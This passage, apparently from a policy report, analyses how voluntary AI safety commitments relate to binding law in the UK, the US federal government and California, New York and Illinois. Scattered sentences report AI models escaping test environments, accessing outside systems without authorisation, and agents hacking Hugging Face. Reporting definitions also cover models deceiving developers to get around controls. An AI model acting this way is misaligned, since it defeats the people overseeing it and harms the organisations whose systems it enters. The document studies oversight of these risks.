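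A week later, ministers tabled an amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes its aim as helping the government understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats. Smith reads it much more broadly, as allowing the government to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run tests and impose sanctions if they refused. The law could cover a developer as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used its model. Smith opposes the clause and describes its widest possible use, but she is right that Parliament had very little time to examine it, because ministers introduced it at the last main stage for amendments.

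The bill was not yet law in early December. The Commons had considered changes made in the Lords on 24 November, and the bill was due back in the Lords on 7 December. Even after the bill passes, the clause will need secondary legislation and a consultation with industry before companies know what they have to do. It is therefore unknown when any duty on AI developers would apply.

The amendment is hard to reconcile with Reynolds's argument. If Britain would lose its access by adopting any binding power over testing, the government took that risk in October, a week after announcing that it had kept the access. Ministers may see a difference between holding a power in reserve and requiring every frontier model to pass a test. A reserve power could even protect the voluntary arrangement, because companies would know what might follow if they stopped cooperating. The threat of mandatory tests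 had this effect in the American chemicals programme of 1998.

### Other reasons for the delay

Changes of government explain some of the delay. The 2024 election removed the ministers who had planned a duty on regulators. Burnham's new government interrupted the work again and disbanded the science and technology department, which had been responsible for AI policy. *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans* (Saran, 2026) describes peers pressing the government in July to explain its strategy and funding. But Starmer's government produced no AI bill despite having two years and a very large majority.

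Fear of the American government better explains the delay in those two years. The reported decision to wait for the Trump administration came in early 2025, well before Reynolds spoke publicly about losing models. Kyle had also proposed making the testing agreements binding in late 2024, apparently without expecting companies to leave. This order of events suggests that access was not the original reason for the delay. It may have become the main reason later, or ministers may cite it because it sounds more respectable than not wanting a fight with Washington. The two fears also overlap, because after October 2026 blocking access was an obvious way for the United States to retaliate.

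Britain's small AI industry also matters, though its effect is less clear. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company, and Britain has no independent developer at the frontier. A law would face little lobbying from British companies, but it would also apply to few of them. At the Labour conference, Narayan argued that Britain lacks the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, and that British copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model in the country. John Buyers, a lawyer quoted by Breese, said the minister was overstating the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed work risks being sued by the owners, but that is not a ban on developing models. Even if Britain's industry is too small to build dangerous models, the country is still exposed to models built elsewhere.

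The July 2024 King's Speech also promised the cyber bill. Ministers introduced it in November 2025, and it was close to becoming law by December 2026, despite the same change of prime minister and the same American administration. It was easier to write because it built on existing regulations. But it also mostly binds hospitals, energy companies and data centres in Britain, which can't threaten to leave. That difference supports the view that ministers held back on frontier AI because they doubted their power over foreign developers.

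If the AI clause becomes law and the institute keeps its early access, ministers will find it much harder to argue that a testing law would end that access.

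## The United States federal government: executive frameworks and stalled bills

British ministers argue that their laws can do little about frontier AI because most of the companies that build it are abroad. Congress can regulate most leading developers because they are American, but by early December 2026 it had passed no law requiring them to show the government a model before release. The federal government created a binding duty to report on frontier models in 2023, but the next president cancelled it, and the government has relied on voluntary arrangements since.

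### A binding duty that lasted less than 15 months

| Date | Event | Months since NIST's framework |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | NIST publishes its AI Risk Management Framework | 0 |
| July 2023 | Seven companies make voluntary commitments to the White House | 6 |
| October 2023 | President Biden orders developers of the largest models to report on them | 9 |
| January 2025 | President Trump revokes Biden's order | 24 |
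| December 2025 | Trump issues an order against state AI laws | 35 |
| June 2026 | Trump orders a voluntary review of frontier models | 41 |
| September 2026 | Six companies sign a White House accord | 44 |

NIST's AI framework is voluntary, like its earlier cybersecurity framework, and describes how an organisation can identify, measure and manage the risks of its AI systems. The July 2023 commitments were more specific. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised, among other things, to have their models tested internally and externally before release. They intended to keep these promises until regulations on much the same issues took effect. The White House announced at the time that it was preparing an executive order.

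Biden signed that order, Executive Order 14110, on 30 October 2023. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defence and carries criminal penalties for wilful violations. Anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations had to tell the Commerce Department about the training, the protection of the model's weights and the safety test results. The department had 90 days to start collecting this information.

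The order was therefore issued three months after the company commitments, and its reporting duty began to apply about six months after them, a shorter lag than in any of the earlier cases. Officials had planned the order while they negotiated the commitments, so this looks like conversion. But the duty was narrow. Developers had to report their test results, though they did not have to run particular tests or wait for permission to release a model.

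The duty was also easy to remove because revoking the order did not require a vote in Congress. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The short lag before the duty applied matters much less given that the duty disappeared a year later.

### The voluntary review of June 2026

Trump's own order on frontier models, Executive Order 14409, nearly failed too. He declined to sign a version on 21 May 2026 because he worried it could weaken America's technological lead, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). He signed on 2 June. Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026) describes the signed text as nearly identical to a draft leaked in May. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) identifies two notable differences, including an important change to how long the government can have a model.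 The May draft would have allowed up to 90 days. Some industry officials wanted 14, and the signed order allows up to 30.

The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a review with four steps:

1. Agencies develop a classified process for measuring how capable AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which ones count as "covered frontier models".
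2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building counts.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" receive it.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organisations such as infrastructure operators can strengthen their defences early.

Agencies had until 1 August to design the framework, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*.

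The 30 days are a maximum, so a company that offered the government two days of access would apparently still be taking part. The period ends when the trusted partners get the model, although news reports, including the Inquirer's, described it as ending at public release. If the partners then have the model for another month before its public release, the government could have had it for 60 days by then.

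The threshold depends only on cyber capabilities, so a model that was unusually good at helping people make biological weapons but mediocre at hacking could fall outside the review.

The order's bar on compulsory licensing is narrow. It states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement, so an agency can't use that section as its legal basis for requiring a licence. But the clause does not remove agencies' powers under other laws, and it can't stop Congress from requiring one. It mainly reassures companies that officials will not make the voluntary review compulsory on their own initiative.

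### What happened on 29 September

The summer's incidents, in which AI agents broke into outside systems, increased the pressure for a law. *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (PBS News, 2026) reported that by mid-September technology executives were asking for regulation while Trump and Congress held back. Two weeks later, a voluntary accord and a binding bill came up in Washington on the same day.

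Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, went to the Senate floor with a bill so new that it had no number. He asked for unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill without a vote if nobody objects. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, blocked it by objecting.

Executives had lunch with Trump at the White House, and later that day the White House released a two-page text signed by the president and by leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Trump, who now calls AI in general "super intelligence", published it as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". It is also titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Companies should have internal controls that monitor what their models can do, including whether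 they hack into systems. An internal team should check that those controls work, and an independent auditor or evaluator should check them again. Finally, an independent committee of the board should receive all the reports and make sure that the company fixes any problems.

Warner's bill, by contrast, would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with the power to set enforceable standards, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

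| | June order | September accord | Warner's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary | Voluntary | Binding |
| Government access to a model | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get it | None | At least 45 days before release |
| Who sets the standards | The NSA decides which models qualify for review | The companies | The AI Safety Board |
| Who hears about incidents | Not covered | The company's own board | The government, within 30 days, or 72 hours for an imminent threat to national security |

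A company could comply fully with the accord without showing the government a model, an audit or an incident report. The accord is therefore a poor substitute for Warner's bill, though a politician who wanted to wait could still cite it as a reason.

### Did the accord block the bill?

According to Roll Call, Cruz objected because he thought the bill gave too much authority to the safety board and the Commerce Department, and he wanted a role for "independent judges". He insisted that a federal standard must also deal with the growing "patchwork" of state AI laws. He described AI as a race with China, and warned against legislating hastily or without both parties. He added that he was already working on a bill about catastrophic risks with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat.

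The accord is not among these reported reasons. The White House also published the text only after he had objected, but this proves little by itself, because a senior Republican could easily have known about it in advance.

The history of his objections is more persuasive. Before the accord existed, Cruz called for "incremental and targeted" AI laws at a committee meeting to consider bills, and warned that Congress might handicap American companies in the race with China (Senate Commerce Committee, *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*). In the summer of 2025 he tried to get a moratorium on state AI laws through the Senate. That September he published a legislative framework that promised to prevent a patchwork of state regulation (Roll Call, 2025).

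Cruz's own bill was also running late before the accord. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill as early as the following week. Nineteen days later, Cruz was still describing his as unfinished. The accord can't have caused a delay that began before it, unless senators were waiting for the White House to finish negotiating.

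Cruz probably objected mainly because of his concern about state laws. He could have tried to amend the board's powers, but accepting a bill that left state laws in place would have meant giving up a goal he had held for more than a year. The complaint about haste also had some merit, since Warner was asking the Senate to pass an unnumbered bill without a vote. On this evidence, the accord did not block the bill, although a news report may leave out part of a senator's speech and senators don't always give their real reasons.

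The objection itself also caused little delay, because even if the Senate had agreed, the bill would still have needed to pass the House and get Trump's signature. Warner may have mainly wanted to make an opponent object in public.

The case of Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, comes closer to showing the accord displacing legislation. After the White House lunch, he declined to commit to any legislation and praised the industry's "statement of principles" and its layers of review. Trump told reporters that the accord was morally binding and that companies should police themselves. But Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) had reported two weeks earlier that consensus was elusive and that Trump opposed regulation. Some House Democrats wanted Johnson to delay a recess until lawmakers passed safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI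 rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. He was under pressure to act, but there is little sign that the accord made him drop a bill he was about to bring to a vote.

The accord also sets no date or condition for codifying its steps. It states only that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps".

### The case for voluntary review, and the case against

A president can order a voluntary review even when Congress can't pass a law. Trump's order gave agencies 60 days to design the framework. No single bill had a majority in Congress in June 2026, so without the order there would probably have been no review.

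Testing also suits a flexible arrangement because dangerous cyber capabilities change with each generation of models, and publishing the exact tests could help attackers or let developers train their models to pass. Companies benefit from the testing, as they do with Britain's institute, and infrastructure operators can repair their software before attackers get the same model.

Voluntary practice could also help legislators write a law. Thom Tillis, a Republican senator from North Carolina, told reporters on the day of the accord that officials should bring the industry together, find out what limits it could operate under, and perhaps develop a certification like those for quality management. Outside auditors don't yet have a settled way to check a frontier developer's controls, and a few years of voluntary audits might produce a workable method for legislators to copy. Londono (2026),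 in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed the accord as a path towards a standard for self-regulation but noted that it left questions unanswered.

However, the developer whose model most needs a review can refuse one. The American nanomaterials programme had this problem when most companies did not report. Participation may well be higher among frontier developers, because there are far fewer of them and officials can contact them more easily, but one developer's refusal could matter more than many missing chemical reports.

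Commercial pressure makes companies more likely to refuse at the worst time. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who co-sponsored Warner's bill, asked on the Senate floor whether companies heading for the biggest share offerings in history would regulate themselves or maximise the value of those offerings. A month's delay could cost such a company a great deal if a rival launched first, but a binding rule would make the rival wait too.

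Outsiders also can't check whether the arrangement works. A coalition led by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, made this argument in a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September (ARI, 2026). The coalition acknowledged that companies had made progress on voluntary transparency, but complained that they had not been fully open about incidents with unreleased models. It wanted the government to set enforceable standards and require independent audits. The accord later that month included audits, but left companies to arrange them.

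A review shortly before release can also come too late, because a model may already have caused harm by the time it reaches the government. Anthropic had reported four cases of Claude models accessing outside systems without authorisation from test environments, and OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed testing incidents. Both the June order and Warner's 45-day access rule have this weakness, though his bill would also have required developers to report incidents. The accord's first layer covers models that hack during training, but only through the company's own controls.

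The argument for the voluntary review is therefore strongest if no law could have passed, which was very likely the case in June 2026, with Trump opposed and Congress divided. That argument is little guide to what the government should do once a law becomes possible. Companies already submitting their models for review would then find it easier to comply with a legal requirement to do so.

### What the competing bills would bind

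The number of federal AI bills grew in the summer of 2026. Sen. Mark Warner's office (2026) announced a package on 21 July that also covered data centres and workers. Two days later, according to the newsletter *The Framework Podcast 07.28.2026* (2026), members of both parties introduced more safety bills, including the AI Kill Switch Act, just after an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment. The FRONTIER Act has been numbered in the House as H.R. 9925, while several competing bills exist only as drafts.

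The proposals differ most in who could stop a dangerous model. Warner would give an agency board the power to set binding standards. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would give companies a legal duty to take reasonable precautions against harm (a duty of care), let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws. This may well be the bill that Cruz, Thune and Klobuchar were negotiating. If so, Cruz was willing to accept strong federal powers as long as the bill also overrode state laws.

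Anthropic's draft would make it harder for the government to block a model. Politico published it on 16 October, after the company circulated it in Congress. The Next Web reported that month that the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and that evaluators would not need a licence. Safety advocates called this weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Requiring a court's approval fits Cruz's wish for "independent judges", though he may have meant something other than a court. It would protect companies from an overreaching agency, but imminent risk is hard to prove for an unreleased model.

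On 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, unveiled a bill that would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, called for mandatory national security testing before release, so support for compulsory testing isn't confined to Democrats.

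Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, has her own framework for frontier AI. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, Londono (2026) thought a federal framework could help consumers and industry, but only if it replaced the patchwork of state laws. As in the privacy debate, a federal law appeals to businesses partly because it would override state laws.

### How a federal law could remove binding duties

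Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law prevails over a state law that conflicts with it. Congress can override state laws explicitly, or courts can conclude that a state rule is incompatible with a federal one. A voluntary framework generally can't override state law, because a company can follow both.

A federal law can set a floor, which lets states demand more, or a ceiling, which doesn't. Warner's bill would give developers 30 days to report most incidents. California already requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. If Congress set Warner's limit as a floor, large developers there would still have 15 days. If it set the limit as a ceiling, they would have 30, so the federal rule would weaken California's. ARI's coalition asked for a floor.

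Congress could also cancel state duties without creating any federal ones. Cruz's 2025 proposal would have come close to doing this. *Ted Cruz plan to punish states that regulate AI shot down* describes a ten-year moratorium under which states that regulated AI would lose access to a $42 billion broadband fund. He later reduced the penalty to exclusion from a $500 million AI fund, though Cantwell's office warned that the wording could still put the larger fund at risk. The Senate rejected the plan 99 to 1. That September, Cruz said the moratorium was "not at all dead", according to Biometric Update.

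The administration then tried to act alone. In a December 2025 executive order, Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked officials to draft a federal law that would override many of them. The law firm Lathrop GPM reads the June 2026 order as building on the December one. But a president can't cancel a state law by executive order, so companies have to obey these laws unless Congress overrides them or a court blocks them.

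Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a compromise drafted in June by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would override state AI laws for three years. The time limit gives Congress a reason to return to the subject, since states could act again when it expires. But three years is a long time in AI. A safety group also complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced systems.

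If Congress cancels binding state duties and leaves only a voluntary federal review, a company that once had to obey a rule can choose whether to follow a framework. A study that counts only federal laws would miss this change because federal duties would stay the same.

### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Three days after the accord, Gold (2026) wrote in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* that the industry's leaders were already preparing for a Democratic Congress despite their warm welcome at the White House. Some of them may have signed the accord partly to have something to offer that Congress, as economic models of self-regulation would predict.

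Cruz will lose the chair of the Commerce Committee, and Cantwell is the obvious candidate to replace him. Democrats will also decide which bills come to a vote. The news site Transformer judged in November that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. But most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, and Trump can veto what passes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses, which would require many Republican votes.

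A deal would probably combine binding federal duties, which Democrats want, with an override of state laws, which many Republicans want. Its value would depend on whether the duties were stronger than the state laws it cancelled. If opponents of such a bill start citing the accord or the June review as proof that a law is unnecessary, the case that voluntary frameworks displace binding rules will be much stronger than it was on 29 September.

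## Company safety commitments and US state laws

While Congress debated frontier AI, California, New York and Illinois passed laws on it. All three laws centre on safety frameworks, which AI developers invented and first published before any law required them.

### What companies promised

In a *company safety policy*, a developer states which dangerous capabilities it tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. Most policies follow an if-then pattern. The developer sets a threshold for a capability, such as giving a novice serious help with a biological weapon. It promises that if tests show a model has crossed the threshold, it will add protections before release, such as filters on the model's answers or tighter security for its weights. Anthropic published one of the first of these policies in September 2023 and still calls it "a voluntary framework" on its website.

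Governments took up the idea at the Seoul summit of May 2024, where sixteen companies from North America, Europe, Asia and the Middle East signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety policy by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the model's risks below its thresholds. The companies chose their own thresholds, and nobody could penalise a company that missed the deadline. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) counted 12 companies that published or updated such a policy in 2025.

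### Did companies keep their earlier promises?

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough test of voluntary promises on AI. It split the eight commitments that companies began making to the White House in July 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses, and scored all 16 signatories. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it met the indicator. Two researchers scored every item separately, agreed on 76% of them, and settled the rest with the whole team.

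The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which signed a year after the first group, scored lowest, at 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety body, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven scored zero and the average was 17%. The paper's results section gives 22.9%, but that can't be right if eleven companies scored zero and none of the others scored above 67%. The next weakest area was rewarding outsiders who report flaws, at 34%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government, because they had agreed to let a federal institute test their models. The highest average was 92%, for labelling AI-generated images and audio, but it is misleading because many companies got full marks by not making models that generate either.

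The study measures how much an outsider can check, so a low score doesn't prove that a company broke its commitments. Apart from one commitment on public reporting, the companies hadn't promised to publish what they did, and publishing detailed security measures could help a thief. The study also can't show whether companies acted because of the commitments, since many would have tested their models anyway.

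### How companies have changed their policies

Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. In February 2026 it dropped that unilateral commitment and separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It cited the absence of law as one reason, saying that governments had acted slowly on AI safety and that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. By July, Anthropic had revised the policy four more times, each time publishing a marked-up comparison with the previous version.

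Other developers had already made their commitments depend on what their rivals did. OpenAI's April 2025 policy allowed it to adjust its requirements if another company released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided it said so publicly. Google DeepMind wrote that its measures would protect society only if other developers provided similar protection. In July 2026, KQED reported that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades nine AI companies, had warned that many were quietly retreating from their safety commitments.

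Some companies have also held back models voluntarily. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused some internal work on its Astra model after it reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks. In November, Anthropic delayed a model by six weeks to develop new protections. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he could delay it further if he wasn't satisfied by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), also published in November, proposed principles for legislation.

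Anthropic's account of its February change is that the lack of a law made its voluntary promise harder to keep. This differs from the usual suspicion that voluntary frameworks delay binding rules. Anthropic had a commercial interest in dropping the promise, so its explanation isn't neutral, but its rivals were in fact free to continue.

### A veto, a report and a second bill

California nearly had a binding law much earlier. In August 2024, three months after the Seoul summit, its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. Wiener used the companies' commitments to argue for the bill, saying it would require the largest developers to carry out safety testing they had already promised to do. Most legislators were not persuaded that the commitments made a law unnecessary.

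Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (California Governor's Office, 2024), he agreed that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe, but objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model and was not based on evidence about what AI systems can do. He also warned that rules covering only large models could give the public "a false sense of security" (quoted in Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025).

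Newsom's veto is weak evidence that voluntary commitments displace binding rules. He did not argue that companies' promises made a law unnecessary, and he mentioned the voluntary guidance that the US AI Safety Institute was preparing only as one example of evidence-based work. He was also under strong political pressure. OpenAI opposed the bill, and eight members of Congress from California had written to him calling its concerns "hypothetical", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. In a reply from his office, Senator Scott Wiener nevertheless attacked reliance on voluntary commitments, which he said "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public".

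Newsom then commissioned a working group led by the academics and policy experts Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Chayes. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the group published that June, took no position on any particular bill. It recommended a "trust but verify" approach, in which companies disclose how they manage risks and others verify those disclosures. In July, Wiener expanded a new bill, SB 53, to put the recommendations into law (Office of Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect in January 2026.

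SB 53 was enacted three months after the expert report, which counts as a framework, and began to apply seven months after it. It was enacted 16 months after the Seoul commitments and began to apply 20 months after them. President Biden's 2023 reporting order was about as quick, but unlike that order, SB 53 would take a vote of the legislature to repeal.

The delay is easier to estimate here than in most cases because SB 1047, which passed both houses, set dates for its duties. If Newsom had signed it, most of them would have applied from January 2025, and its audit requirement from January 2026. The duties that SB 53 kept therefore took effect about 12 months later than they would have under SB 1047, unless a court would have blocked that law. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have sped up state AI policy "by about two years". That estimate is too long for the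 duties SB 53 kept, but it may be too short for those it dropped.

### The two bills compared

| Subject | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (in force since 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety policy | Developer must adopt protocols before training, with reasonable measures to prevent critical harm | Large developer must write, publish and follow a policy of its own design |
| Dangerous models | No release if a model poses an unreasonable risk | No ban |
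| Shutdown | Developer must be able to shut the whole system down | No duty |
| Audits | Outside auditor every year | None; the policy must describe any use of outside assessors |
| Incident reports | To the attorney general within 72 hours | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to an authority such as the police within 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
| Model reports | Developer must publish its safety protocol and audit report, with redactions | Developer must also publish a report with each new model |
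| Internal use | Safety duties begin before training | Large developer must send the state regular summaries of risks from using its own models |
| Updating the rules | A new state board can change which models the law covers | A state department advises the legislature |
| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of computing power for training, then 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

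SB 53 kept most of SB 1047's disclosure duties and added some, but it dropped nearly every duty that would have limited what a developer could build or release. Voluntary commitments therefore became law that year, but in a weaker form than first proposed. SB 53's penalties were also much lower. SB 1047 covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, so its maximum fine for a first violation would have started at about $10 million.

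Voluntary commitments explain little of this dilution, because the law required less than voluntary texts did on both deployment and outside assessment. At Seoul, companies had promised not to deploy a model whose risks they couldn't keep below their thresholds, but SB 53 doesn't directly require this. The working group had also recommended outside assessment. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in July 2025 that Wiener's amendments would turn this into compulsory annual audits, which the draft delayed until 2030 to give a new auditing industry time to grow. By September, the bill no longer included the audits.

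Bargaining with opponents explains more of the weakening of SB 53. According to the committee's September analysis, legislators narrowed the bill to address opposition concerns. Besides removing the audits, they raised the revenue threshold for a "large" developer from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and stopped the attorney general from updating the law's scope. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. A later article, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025), describes how late amendments narrowed the group of workers the law protects. The law now covers employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer elsewhere in the company who notices a danger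 may have no protection.

The defeat of SB 1047 also changed what other legislators proposed. Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that state bills moved from liability towards transparency, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047.

### How a promise becomes enforceable

SB 53 applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Three clauses give a company's promises legal force:

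- The developer must comply with its published policy, so breaking it breaks the law.
- It must not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it complies.
- If it changes the policy materially, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

The attorney general can seek the $1 million penalty for a violation, according to the law firm O’Melveny.

Other clauses let the developer set its own standards. Its policy must describe how it approaches ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors and the security of model weights, but the law doesn't specify what that approach should be. The developer can lower a threshold as long as it explains why. It can also redact trade secrets, and a false statement isn't a violation if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time.

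A developer that promises to have outsiders test every model breaks the law if it skips the test once, but one that promises only to "consider" outside testing complies even if it never does any. The law therefore gives companies a reason to write vague policies, although customers, employees and insurers may push them to be specific.

Fortune (2026) reported in February on an early complaint by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without following its own policy. OpenAI had rated the model as a high cybersecurity risk, and its policy called for safeguards against such a model deceiving its developers or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said these safeguards appeared to be missing. OpenAI replied that the policy's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards to apply only if the model could also work autonomously for long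 periods. The alleged breach would violate state law under SB 53, whereas before January 2026 it would only have broken a voluntary commitment.

A company can also make some safety commitments that the law does not enforce. Anthropic wrote a separate document to comply with SB 53 and kept its older safety policy as a voluntary one, so it can revise that policy without necessarily changing what California can enforce. The law's ban on misleading statements still offers some protection, because it covers a developer's statements about managing catastrophic risk generally, including those outside the compliance document.

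### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act uses almost the same definitions as SB 53 but sets a shorter deadline. From 1 January 2027, frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Large developers must also register with the state and publish a safety policy. Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) points out that the incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, as they are in California. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

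The version that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 was much stricter. It would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it closer to California's law.

Illinois went further than California or New York. Its SB 315, enacted by July 2026 and due to start in 2027, requires independent audits, so an auditor can check whether a company did what it promised. In California, checking this depends mostly on the company's own statements. SB 315 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting process, with monthly updates for the employee who raised the concern and quarterly summaries for directors, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois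 Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York's act has no whistleblower protections.

New York is still building its enforcement. Its new AI oversight office had just made its first full-time hire in September, according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026). The office opened registration on 10 November. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit dedicated to enforcing the RAISE Act, according to *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026).

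### The hack that nobody had to report

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, which tested California's reporting duty under SB 53. A state emergency official said at a legislative hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The public learned about it because Hugging Face and then OpenAI chose to disclose it.

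Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain why the duty to report was so narrow. California, New York and Illinois define four kinds of critical safety incident identically, and three of the four kinds require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that the risk of a catastrophe has materially increased. Arnold and Llerena think the Hugging Face hack might meet some of these conditions but perhaps not all. They add that officials may need a report before they can tell whether an incident involved deception or raised the risk.

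Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the hack, and it probably had a better chance of doing so than SB 53. SB 1047 counted a model acting without a user's request, or a critical failure of a developer's controls, as an incident if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The bill required neither injury nor deception, although OpenAI could still have disputed the increase in risk. Late amendments to SB 53 in 2025 limited some kinds of incident to those that cause harm, which may have deprived the state of information in 2026.

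OpenAI allowed the research groups METR and Redwood Research to investigate but limited them to 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregularities in May. The groups also agreed not to examine whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded. An auditor with a legal mandate could have insisted on seeing more.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the hack. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Starting in 2027, the state must publish annual summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports, without naming the companies.

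### Source of the text, or limit on the law?

On a favourable reading, company commitments made these laws possible by giving legislators a kind of document they could require. Anthropic supported SB 53, and the state senate passed an earlier version 37 to 0. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a consensus is emerging on published safety policies, with similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

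Critics answer that such laws let companies decide how much to promise and require only that they keep those promises. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) criticizes the law for having no systematic way to verify compliance and relying on news reports, tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Newsom himself said the bill "does a little, not enough". The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a guide to implementing such laws, defends the approach as a way to gather evidence for later policy. But it also says California must strengthen independent evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

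The favourable reading explains the form and speed of the laws well. It is harder to credit the commitments with the decision to legislate, because California's legislature was ready to pass a stricter law in 2024. The critics are right that the laws are modest, but this is because the governors of California and New York each refused to sign a stricter bill as it stood. The commitments didn't set the limit, since SB 53 requires less on dangerous models than companies promised in Seoul. It also requires less on audits than the expert report recommended.

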